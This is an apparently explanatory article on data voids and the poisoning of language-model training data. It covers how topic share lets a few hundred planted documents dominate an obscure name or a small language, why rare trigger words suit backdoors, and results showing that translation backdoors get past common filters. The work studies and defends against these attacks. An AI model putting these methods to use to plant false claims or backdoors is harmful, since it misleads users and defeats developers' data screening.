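# Data Voids in Language Model Training: How a Little Text Can Dominate a Niche Topic

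## What a data void is, and three ways to measure an attacker's share

A data void is a search term or subject on which little or no reliable text exists. Researchers first described data voids in search engines, where a gap in the available pages lets a determined publisher decide what people find. Data voids also matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because developers train these models mostly on text from the web. Data poisoning means placing text in that training data to change a model's behavior. How much text an attacker needs may depend a good deal on how many people write about the subject.

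Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies, put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 archive alone. Someone with a thousand pages in that archive would account for roughly one page in two million, which may seem too small a share to matter.

The assumption fails for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. For their primer *Data Voids* (2018), Golebiewski, a project manager at Bing, and boyd, a technology researcher, searched for the town. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held mostly entries that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country, along with a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. Bing's logs for February 2018 showed only a handful of queries for the town, probably the researchers' own. Golebiewski and boyd judged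 that a new website using the town's name could reach the front page fairly easily with a little work on its search ranking. Its owner would need only a fair share of what people have written about Harrold-Oklaunion, which would be too small a share of the web to notice.

### Where the idea comes from

Michael Golebiewski coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. He and danah boyd had been watching the problem since 2016, as boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024). People on web forums were discussing how to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used. Conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers would create many pages around a phrase and then get others to search for it. Google took the problem seriously but called it an "information gap", which according to boyd let it avoid using a term coined by a Microsoft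 employee.

People exploited data voids before the term existed. In 2004 a marketing company offered prizes for getting a page to the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how search-ranking specialists filled the web with the phrase within weeks. A blogger, Anil Dash, beat them by writing one post and asking readers to link to it, and the post was still Google's first result fifteen years later.

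The 2018 primer listed three kinds of data void. Golebiewski and boyd listed five in the fuller 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, and later work has mostly used those five.

The first is breaking news. After the November 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, forum users posted claims on Twitter and Reddit that tied the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement before reliable reports existed, and a *Newsweek* headline then repeated the claim. Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators create content around before pushing them into the news. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) traces how "crisis actor" went from meaning a performer in an emergency drill to being conspiracy theorists' label for real victims of shootings. Outdated terms are ones that reliable writers have dropped but people still search for. *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*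 (boyd, 2019) imagines a student who looks up "social justice" on YouTube and first finds a video by PragerU, a conservative organisation, that presents the idea as a fabrication.

Fragmented concepts arise when two phrasings of one subject lead to separate bodies of text. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate clusters of pages with different political leanings. Problematic queries are loaded questions, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", that authoritative sources rarely address in the same words.

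Some of this doesn't apply to training data. A breaking-news void lasts hours or days, but a training corpus collects pages over months or years, so it includes the corrections as well as the rumours. EC and colleagues found that the *Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story only hours or days after searches for Sutherland Springs had died down. That was too late for most searchers but early enough for almost any later training run. Outdated terms are a problem in search partly because search engines favour new pages. They are less of a problem in a corpus built from many years of crawls, which has no built-in preference for new pages and still includes the older, better text.

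Strategic new terms create data voids in training data just as they do in search. When an attacker coins a phrase, every training document that contains it is the attacker's until somebody else starts using it. It is less clear how well fragmented concepts and problematic queries carry over from search. A search engine may fail to connect a loaded phrase with the ordinary one, but a language model can learn that the two refer to the same thing, and then genuine text that uses the ordinary phrase would counteract the planted text. Experiments are needed to measure how far this happens.

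Harrold-Oklaunion fits none of the five very well, but it may be the most relevant case. Its void is permanent and has nothing to do with news or politics. EC and colleagues call the quiet state of a void its "long tail". Few people search during this state, and problematic text can stand uncorrected for years. For a search engine, such a void is mostly harmless until something prompts people to search for the topic. But a language model can be trained on the planted text long before anybody has a reason to ask about it.

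### From web page to assistant

A web page must pass through several stages before it can influence a language model. First a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to capture it. The developer then filters the captured pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model whose developers publish their data methods, shows how much this filtering can remove. Most of the corpus came from Common Crawl. The developers dropped pages whose addresses contained blacklisted words, stripped out boilerplate such as "items in cart", discarded documents that had lost too much of their text in these cuts, and kept only text that a classifier identified as English. This stage reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, a loss of about 85%.

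Not every page captured in a crawl ends up in a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text. Two crawls had captured 36 of these pages, but a search of the matching parts of FineWeb, a public training corpus, found one. The survival rate is the fraction of attempted placements that end up in the final corpus, and an attacker has to account for it.

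Developers first train a model on the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text that remains after filtering and the removal of duplicates. Software cuts the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the correct tokens a little more likely. A page can affect the model only through these adjustments, because the model has no library of documents to consult afterwards. Its effect, if any, is a very small change spread over billions of parameters, and pages that repeat the same claim tend to push the parameters in the same direction.

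A model at this stage mostly just continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, training it further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and mostly shapes how the model behaves. It is unlikely to include a correction to a false claim about a town of 500 people, because nobody would think to write one.

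A poisoner can try to plant either a false claim or a backdoor. The model is meant to repeat a false claim, for instance that a particular supplement is safe for children, to anyone who asks. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The behaviour need not be related to the trigger's meaning. For example, an attacker might publish documents in which a made-up word always comes before a run of gibberish. A model trained on enough of them would behave normally until a user typed that word. Attackers like made-up or very rare words because ordinary text then never contradicts what the model learned about the trigger, so a good trigger sits in a data void by design. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 documents are enough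 to plant a backdoor.

A false claim about an obscure subject only partly resembles a backdoor. The subject's name acts somewhat like a trigger, since the model produces the claim only when someone mentions the name. But genuine documents may contradict the claim, and the model's output then depends on how training resolves the conflict. Results about backdoors therefore don't automatically apply to false claims.

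### Learned text and fetched text

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so planted text can reach their answers through search as well as through training data. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented supplement, "Ulvexa". The seller picks a name that appears nowhere online, publishes a few pages about it, and posts in a parents' forum that nothing else helped. A parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child. The chatbot searches, finds only the seller's pages, and writes a confident answer with citations. The model's training played no part in the claim, because the name did not appear in its training data.

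For the training route, an attacker's text has to survive the crawl and the filters, usually in many copies or variants, and the attacker then has to wait months for a model to appear. Once the model has learned the text, the effect lasts even if the original pages disappear, and the answer has no link that a user could follow to the source. For the search route, tests on live chatbots have found that a single page can be enough, and it can work within days. But the page has to stay online and keep its ranking, and the search company can end the attack by removing it. Guerra and colleagues study only the search route and explicitly exclude training-time poisoning from their threat model.

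A chatbot's answer often doesn't show whether a falsehood came from training or live search. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports a case from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media announced the death of a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military command denied that any such instructor existed. Before then, searches for the name had turned up little except an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi writes of chatbots "absorbing" falsehoods, which suggests training, but the story was only five months old when the article came out, so live search would explain the answers at least as well.

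The term "LLM grooming" adds to the confusion because it covers both routes. It means seeding false claims online so that they enter training data or the search indexes that chatbots use. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit of four chatbots, treats grooming and data voids as rival explanations for Russian disinformation in the chatbots' answers. That contrast suits the audit's question of whether deliberate flooding had worked. It would mislead here, because a void is a condition of the available text, and an attacker can exploit it by planting text through either route.

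### Corpus share, poison count and topic share

For the training route, there are three ways to say how much an attacker has planted. Corpus share is the attacker's text as a fraction of the whole training corpus. Poison count is the absolute number of the attacker's documents that the model is trained on. Topic share is the attacker's documents as a fraction of all training documents on one topic. If the attacker has *a* documents in a corpus of *N*, and *g* genuine documents deal with the same topic, then

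- poison count = *a*
- corpus share = *a* / *N*
- topic share = *a* / (*a* + *g*)

Suppose a person's name appears in 200 genuine documents in a corpus of ten billion, and an attacker gets 800 documents about this person through the filters. The attacker's corpus share is 800 out of ten billion, or 0.000008%. The topic share is 800 out of 1,000, so four in every five documents from which the model could learn about this person are the attacker's. If the attacker had instead added 800 documents about a popular subject with a million genuine ones, the topic share would be about 0.08%.

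| | Obscure name | Popular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Poison count | 800 | 800 |
| Corpus share | 0.000008% | 0.000008% |
| Topic share | 80% | 0.08% |

Corpus share is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show how they differ. It also changes for reasons unrelated to the attack. If the developer doubles the corpus with text about other things, the attacker's corpus share halves, but the other two measures stay the same and the model still trains on the same thousand documents about the name. A defender who believes that poisoning takes 0.1% of a corpus expects an attack to need ten million documents. Yet even Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, and few people would call it a negligible source of facts.

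Rearranging the last formula shows that an attacker needs *g* × *t* / (1 − *t*) documents to hold a topic share *t* against *g* genuine documents. Against 200 genuine documents, that means 200 documents for half the topic, 800 for 80% and 19,800 for 99%. Against a million, the attacker needs four million documents for 80%. For a given share, the number needed rises in proportion to the number of genuine documents. If there are none, as with a newly invented phrase, a single document has a topic share of 100%.

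That last case is also a reason not to rely on topic share alone. A model may learn nothing from one document among ten billion, even if that document is the only one on its topic. The learning threshold is the smallest amount of exposure a model needs to learn a fact or behaviour, and poison count is the measure most directly related to it. Topic share becomes important once there is a competing account for the model to learn.

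Topic share is also the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to decide which documents are on the topic. Most of the pages about Harrold-Oklaunion were automatic weather and property listings. Counting every page that names the town would include these listings and make the attacker's share look small. But if the planted claim were about a crime there, a weather page would not contain anything to contradict it, and the attacker's share of the documents relevant to the claim could be close to 100%.

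## How little text exists on rare names and niche subjects

In the formula for topic share, *g* is the number of genuine documents on a topic, which determines how many documents an attacker needs. A few developers publish their training corpora, so researchers can count how often particular people, places and facts appear, and they have found that most names are very rare.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

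Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large attempts to connect such counts with how accurately a model answers questions, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They started with trivia questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. Each question and its answer involve two entities (named people, places or things), here Dante and Florence. They ran an entity linker, a program that works out which entity a piece of text refers to, over five corpora totalling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They counted any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant to the question, because a text that names both often states the connection too.

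Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around ten thousand.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read a background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had lost only a few, the two models differed little, since both did badly.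 The deletions removed about 30% of C4, which made the retrained model slightly weaker in general, but probably not by enough to explain the drop.

These results are least informative about true data voids. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents because they assumed the entity linker had made a mistake. Trivia questions also rarely cover subjects as obscure as Harrold-Oklaunion, and most of those in the study concerned facts with between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents.

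BLOOM dates from 2022, but newer models still struggle with rare names. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, on married couples in which one spouse was famous and the other obscure. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question began with the famous name and only 45% when it began with the obscure one. When both spouses were famous, the order made no real difference.

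### From hundreds of millions of mentions to under a thousand

For the same study, He and colleagues counted how often the entities in Wikidata5M appear in Dolma 1.7, an open 11-terabyte corpus. Wikidata5M lists roughly five million people, places and things from the database linked to Wikipedia. The researchers built an FM-index to search the corpus, a compressed index that finds every occurrence of a phrase without rereading the text. About two-thirds of the entities with English names had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000. Dolma 1.7 contains 2.6 trillion tokens, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), so a name with 1,000 mentions appears on average once every 2.6 billion tokens, roughly the length of 20,000 novels.

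No published source appears to compare document counts for a famous, a moderately known and an obscure name in one open corpus. The closest figures are counts of mentions, and a single document can contain many. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, searched OLMo 2's pretraining corpus for the names of 215 countries and territories, adding together the counts for variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States".

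| Name or group | Mentions | Corpus | Source and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 441 million | OLMo 2's corpus | Chan and colleagues, batch text search |
| Brazil | 67.3 million | OLMo 2's corpus | Chan and colleagues, batch text search |
| Luxembourg | 6.8 million | OLMo 2's corpus | Chan and colleagues, batch text search |
| Most-mentioned 5% of English-named entities | over 100,000 | Dolma 1.7 | He and colleagues, FM-index |
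| Least-mentioned two-thirds | under 1,000 | Dolma 1.7 | He and colleagues, FM-index |

Luxembourg is far from being a data void, even though it is mentioned much less often than China. If an attacker added 1,000 mentions of Luxembourg, they would make up about 0.015% of all mentions of the country. For a person whose name had 500 genuine mentions, the same 1,000 would make up two-thirds of the total. Wikidata5M includes only entities that someone chose to record, so the many private individuals, small firms and villages outside it are probably mentioned even less often.

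In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) sort rarely mentioned knowledge into four kinds: linguistic, cultural, specialised and temporal. The linguistic kind includes low-resource languages. The cultural kind includes holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, which models rank much less accurately than American ones. The specialised kind includes rare diseases, local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. The temporal kind includes events too recent for the training data and history that few people discuss online. Badhe and colleagues consider low frequency necessary for knowledge to count as long-tail, but not sufficient. They also report that models asked about such subjects often give fluent wrong answers when they should express doubt.

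Popularity is a poor guide to which subjects have little training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed Olmo 3's entire training data, 7.4 trillion tokens, with infini-gram, a tool for counting exact phrases in very large corpora. They compared the counts for 2,000 entities with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across all entities (1 would mean identical rankings), but only 0.10 among the least-mentioned ones, and about zero for the people and places in that group. Correlations usually shrink when a comparison covers a narrow range, so the low figures somewhat overstate how poorly page views track the amount of text. Still, page views would be little help in judging which of two obscure people is mentioned more often.

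Search engine result counts are a better guide to how often a phrase appears in training text. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) compared the number of Google results for a phrase with its count in four large web-based corpora, including C4 and Dolma 1.7, and found rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.96. Their phrases ranged from "the film" to long, rarely repeated descriptions, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could find subjects with little text with little effort and without access to any training corpus. Subjects with little text in one corpus also tend to have little in others. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the relevant-document counts in their five corpora, so a developer can't count on filling a void by switching to a different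 collection of web text.

### Why raw counts mislead

Many documents that name a subject contain nothing useful about it. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something related, and 40% contained nothing relevant. Ten documents counted as relevant may therefore include only three or four that state the fact. An attacker who wanted to outnumber those four to one might need about 13 documents, rather than the 40 implied by the raw count.

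Ambiguous names inflate counts further. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the entities in English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. It then compared searches of these labels with ordinary text searches, using a language model to judge the matches. More than 97% of the passages found through the labels were about the right entity, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name and 27% for a search that ignored case and included every alias. He et al. also added up matches for all of an entity's aliases, so their counts are probably too high for many entities, and the share with fewer than 1,000 true mentions may be larger than two-thirds. Text searches also miss indirect references such as "his hometown", but this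 affects document counts less, since a document about a place will usually name it at least once.

A well-documented subject can also have a poorly documented name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about each entity using different names for it. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test on the same model, 23.7% of name pairs produced one right answer and one wrong one. Changes in spelling or punctuation did little harm, while abbreviations and alternative names did much more.

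In the models whose training data Nishida and colleagues could search, accuracy depended on how common the particular name was, and often also on how common the entity was under all its names together. This is relevant to fragmented concepts such as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles", because genuine text under the usual name seems to give an unusual name some protection, though less than the total count for all its names would suggest. An attacker might have more success writing about a famous person's forgotten pseudonym than about the famous name.

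Duplicates can also distort a count. A news agency story that 80 newspapers reprint adds 80 documents but only one account of the event. Developers usually remove some duplicates before training and filter out other documents, so a count from the raw crawl includes text that the model never trained on. Counting in a finished corpus avoids this only if the model trained on that exact corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that Dolma 1.7 only approximates the mixture used for OLMo 2, so He and colleagues tested OLMo 2 against counts from a somewhat different body of text.

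Apart from the missed indirect references, most of these errors make a subject look better covered than it is.

### When good sources block the crawlers

Topic share can also rise without an attack if genuine documents disappear from the crawl. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file listing which crawlers may fetch which pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) covers 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the news-rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

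Common Crawl's CCBot is the most relevant crawler here because many training corpora begin with its archive. By May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, up from 4.8% in September 2023. Only 3.1% of the misinformation sites barred it.

Suppose reputable sites have published 100 articles about a minor political scandal and misinformation sites have published 20. If a crawler collects everything, the misinformation sites have a topic share of 17%. If both groups block CCBot at the May 2025 rates, and each site has published about the same amount, roughly 52 reputable articles and 19 misleading ones remain. The misinformation sites' share rises to 27%, although they have published nothing new. An attacker trying to outnumber the reputable articles four to one would have needed 400 documents before the blocking and would need about 207 after it.

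Blocking crawlers has a less predictable effect on obscure subjects. Hundreds of outlets cover a national election, and blocking removes a fairly steady fraction of their articles. A small town may have only one local newspaper, so nearly all the genuine reporting on the town can vanish or remain depending on whether that paper blocks the crawler. The three most restrictive sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found, each barring 54 AI crawlers, belonged to regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee.

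The shift in training data is probably smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers complied or what ended up in any training corpus. Common Crawl's older archives still hold pages collected before the blocks, and a developer can buy a newspaper's archive directly. Some sites refuse to send pages to particular crawlers, whatever their robots.txt file says. About a quarter of the reputable sites and about a quarter of the misinformation sites did this to requests labelled as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Only 3% of the misinformation sites barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, against 42% of the reputable ones, so misinformation sites are less open than their files suggest, though still more open than reputable sites. The study covers only news sites, and their blocks don't affect the encyclopedia entries, government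 records and hobbyists' pages that make up much of what exists on many niche subjects.

### From a thin topic to a planted claim

Counts can show how little text exists on a topic, and so roughly how many documents an attacker would need to outnumber the genuine ones. They are much weaker evidence of what a model will learn. Gottesman and colleagues tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned about 8% of the facts whose two entities appeared together in one to ten passages, and forgot about 5% of the facts whose entities appeared together in more than a thousand. When *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) swapped in documents that mentioned both entities and retrained a model, its accuracy on the related facts rose. But the results also suggested that the model learned from documents that did not mention both entities, which a count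 like Kandpal and colleagues' would leave out.

These counts also don't separate documents that support a claim from documents that contradict it. In Kandpal and colleagues' method, a page arguing that Dante was born in Siena would still count towards the Florence answer as long as it mentioned Florence. This hardly matters for trivia, where few people dispute the answer, but it means that BLOOM's rising accuracy applies to facts with no serious competing claim. Even when the counts put an attacker's topic share at 80%, they don't show which account the model will repeat.

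## Low-resource languages

Low-resource languages have little text available for training, so only a few pages may cover even an ordinary subject, such as a tax rule or a vaccine. The total number of pages in a language also limits how many genuine documents an attacker would have to outnumber on any topic in that language.

### From 860 million pages to about 2,000

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, lists the shares of 30 languages in Common Crawl's March 2026 archive. The table converts some of these shares to page counts, assuming the archive has 2.1 billion pages, the size Common Crawl (2026) reported for February. The last column treats each language as a single topic and gives the share an attacker would hold after adding 1,000 pages.

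| Language | Share of pages | Approximate pages | Attacker's share with 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 860 million | 0.0001% |
| German | 5.98% | 126 million | 0.0008% |
| Polish | 2.04% | 43 million | 0.002% |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 7.8 million | 0.01% |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 800,000 | 0.1% |
| Khmer | 0.009% | 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 63,000 | 1.6% |
| Tigrinya | 0.001% | 21,000 | 4.5% |
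| Fijian | 0.0001% | 2,100 | 32% |

Burkert and colleagues round Fijian's share to a single digit, so the true count could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,000 pages.

Most languages are less exposed than Fijian. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian had 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, or about 15 million, and argues that a language with this much text can't fairly be described as simply short of digital text. An attacker could not flood Persian as a whole, just as they could not flood Finnish, though particular Persian topics may still have little text.

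The amount of text in a language also has little to do with how many people speak it. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and Tagalog about 80 million, yet Icelandic has nearly four times Tagalog's share of the crawl. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine web, which is mostly in English. Someone writing in Tagalog therefore competes with roughly 210,000 pages for the attention of 80 million people.

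These counts are rough. Common Crawl labels each page with the main language detected by a program called CLD2, which recognises only 160 languages. A page with English menus and a few paragraphs of Guarani could easily count as English. Burkert and colleagues also warn that the shares of languages written in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer and Tigrinya, are probably too low.

Developers usually pool many crawls, which gives small languages more pages than any single archive does. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an open corpus built this way, with filters that adapt to each language's statistics. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb2 holds over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Its English counterpart, FineWeb, has over 15 trillion tokens.

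Li and colleagues' figures also give a rough page count for Khmer in FineWeb2. They found about 82,000 pages from Cambodian state media outside the English corpus. If nearly all of these are in Khmer, the language has at least 1.4 million pages in FineWeb2, about seven times as many as in the March crawl. An attacker would then have to add at least 155,000 pages to supply a tenth of all Khmer text. That would be a lot of work, but supplying a tenth of the Khmer text on a single topic would take far fewer pages.

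### Languages with few writers

In a small language, one person or program can write a large part of the existing text. In August 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, often in English with some words swapped for Scots ones. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias, with about six million articles. Lsjbot, a program written by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, generated most of them, largely short entries on species and places.

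Very few contributors to Greenlandic Wikipedia spoke the language, and some of the others relied on machine translation. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked Wikimedia to close the site, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

None of these cases was an attack. The teenager seems to have wanted to help, and Johansson ran the bot openly. But they show how little it takes to supply much of a language's text, and how long poor text can stay up when few readers can judge it. Developers also tend to trust Wikipedia as a source.

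State media play a similar part in several languages. Li and colleagues matched the web addresses of state-owned and state-influenced news outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb2. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.8% of the Khmer. Russian state media publish far more than the outlets in those languages, but state outlets supplied only 1.0% of the Russian pages because so many other people write in Russian.

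A high share of state media doesn't always mean a high share of propaganda. Most state media pages in Hausa, and all of those in Norwegian Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic, came from outlets that Li and colleagues class as editorially independent. Their "controlled" group is also broader than it sounds, since it includes the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, an agency that their source database reclassified in 2025.

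There is some evidence that such text can shift a model. According to Li and colleagues, Waight and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated Chinese media in multilingual training corpora and then trained models further on it, which made the models more favourable towards the Chinese government. The effect came from deliberately adding more of this text, so it doesn't measure how much the same articles matter at their natural share of the training data. Li and colleagues' own experiment with models tested retrieval and involved no training on the articles.

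Their counts also suggest that blocking crawlers changes what ends up in a finished corpus, a question the surveys of robots.txt files left open. Among the state media pages in English FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets was around 60% until mid-2024 and reached 93% by mid-2025. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the final figure is still 82%. A language with a single independent broadcaster is especially exposed, because one opt-out could remove that source from later crawls.

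Much of the text that a corpus labels as a small language may not be usable text in that language. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 2022 audit of multilingual datasets by Kreutzer and colleagues, who found no usable text for some low-resource languages. In CCAligned, a collection of web pages paired with their translations, about 9% of the content was in the wrong language. As with pages that merely mention a name, an attacker has less text to compete with than the raw count suggests.

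This text is also hard to check automatically. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences whose correctness depends on grammar that English lacks, and asked more than 50 models whether each sentence contained an error. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models more often accepted bad sentences than rejected good ones. The linguists had picked sentences that fooled weaker models, so the scores understate everyday competence. Translation gives a fairer picture of the gap between languages. Its quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, although newer models are narrowing the gap. A language model used to screen training text would probably be least reliable in the languages that most need screening.

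### Repeating small languages to balance the mix

If developers trained on web text in its natural proportions, a model would hardly ever see a small language. Many therefore show the model small languages more often and large ones less often. A common method raises each language's raw share *q* to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

training share ∝ *q*^α

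With α = 1 the mix is unchanged, and with α = 0 every language gets an equal share. If English makes up 45% of the raw text and a small language makes up 0.001%, there are 45,000 English tokens for each token of the small language. Weighting with α = 0.3 reduces that ratio to 45,000^0.3, or about 25, so the small language gains a factor of 45,000^0.7, or about 1,800, relative to English.

The gain is largest for the languages with the least text. Based on each language's share of the March crawl, Icelandic would gain a factor of about 130 relative to English, and Fijian a factor of about 8,500.

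The weighting applies to planted text as well as genuine text. If an attacker wrote a tenth of the text in the example's small language, the raw corpus would contain one of the attacker's tokens for every 450,000 English ones, but the model would train on one for every 250. The attacker's share of the language would still be 10%, so the weighting doesn't help the attacker outnumber genuine writers. It does help planted text get past the learning threshold, to the extent that training on a page again has the same effect as training on a new one.

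This is another reason to distrust corpus share as a measure. A developer who calculates it from the raw text would underestimate how much weight poisoned text in a small language has in training relative to English text, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

In practice the factor is usually smaller. Under the formula, a model trained once on all the English would have to repeat the small language's text 1,800 times, and a model that repeats text that often tends to memorise it. XLM-R (2019) and mT5 (2020), multilingual models from Facebook and Google, both used α = 0.3. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) uses a method based on UniMax, which spreads training more evenly across languages but limits how many times the model repeats each one's text. With a limit of five passes, each planted page would count at most five times. Many leading developers publish nothing about their language mix, so outsiders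 cannot work out the factor for their models.

### Poisoning one language pair to reach another

Some of the most direct tests of poisoning in a small language come from machine translation. Wang and colleagues trained translation models on 98.8 million sentence pairs in English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. Of these pairs, 54 million were Indonesian–English and only 430,000 were Malay–Javanese. They planted poison only among the Malay–Javanese pairs, then tested whether it affected translation from Indonesian into English.

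Wang and colleagues wanted to create a backdoor that would insert an attacker's chosen word into a translation, so that "Einstein", for instance, would become "Dopey Einstein". They made the poisoned data in three ways. They inserted the trigger and the attacker's word at random into existing sentence pairs, replaced the trigger's translation in pairs that already contained it, and added doctored Indonesian–English pairs to the Malay–Javanese data under the wrong label.

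They used 1,024 poisoned pairs, about 0.001% of the corpus and 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data. For each trigger, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences containing it and counted how often the attacker's word appeared in the output. They also ran the poisoned pairs through two common filters. One checks whether a sentence is in the right language, and the other, based on a tool called LASER, checks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each filter discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of the data.

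| Type of poison | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English | Left after language filter | Left after meaning filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 18% | 14% | 76% | 91% |
| Replaced translation | 40% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Mislabelled sentences | 27% | 20% | 51% | over 99.9% |

These results are for models trained from scratch. Models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from an existing translation system were slightly more resistant in most translation directions.

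A filter that could not tell poison from clean text would leave about 80% of the poison. The language filter caught many of the mislabelled sentences, as expected, but almost none of the replaced translations. Wang and colleagues had used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the replacements, and its simple, tidy text scored higher than the genuine Malay–Javanese data, which was very noisy. The meaning filter did worse than chance on all three. Inserting words at random even raised its scores in low-resource pairs, but not in high-resource ones.

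Filters can also fail in well-resourced languages. Wang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2021), who poisoned English–German parallel text and found that a filter called Bicleaner could not effectively stop carefully designed poison. In Malay–Javanese, even carelessly designed poison got through.

Ordinary quality tests would have missed most of this. The mislabelled sentences cut the Malay-to-Javanese BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 16.0 to 11.2, but the other two methods left it about the same or slightly higher.

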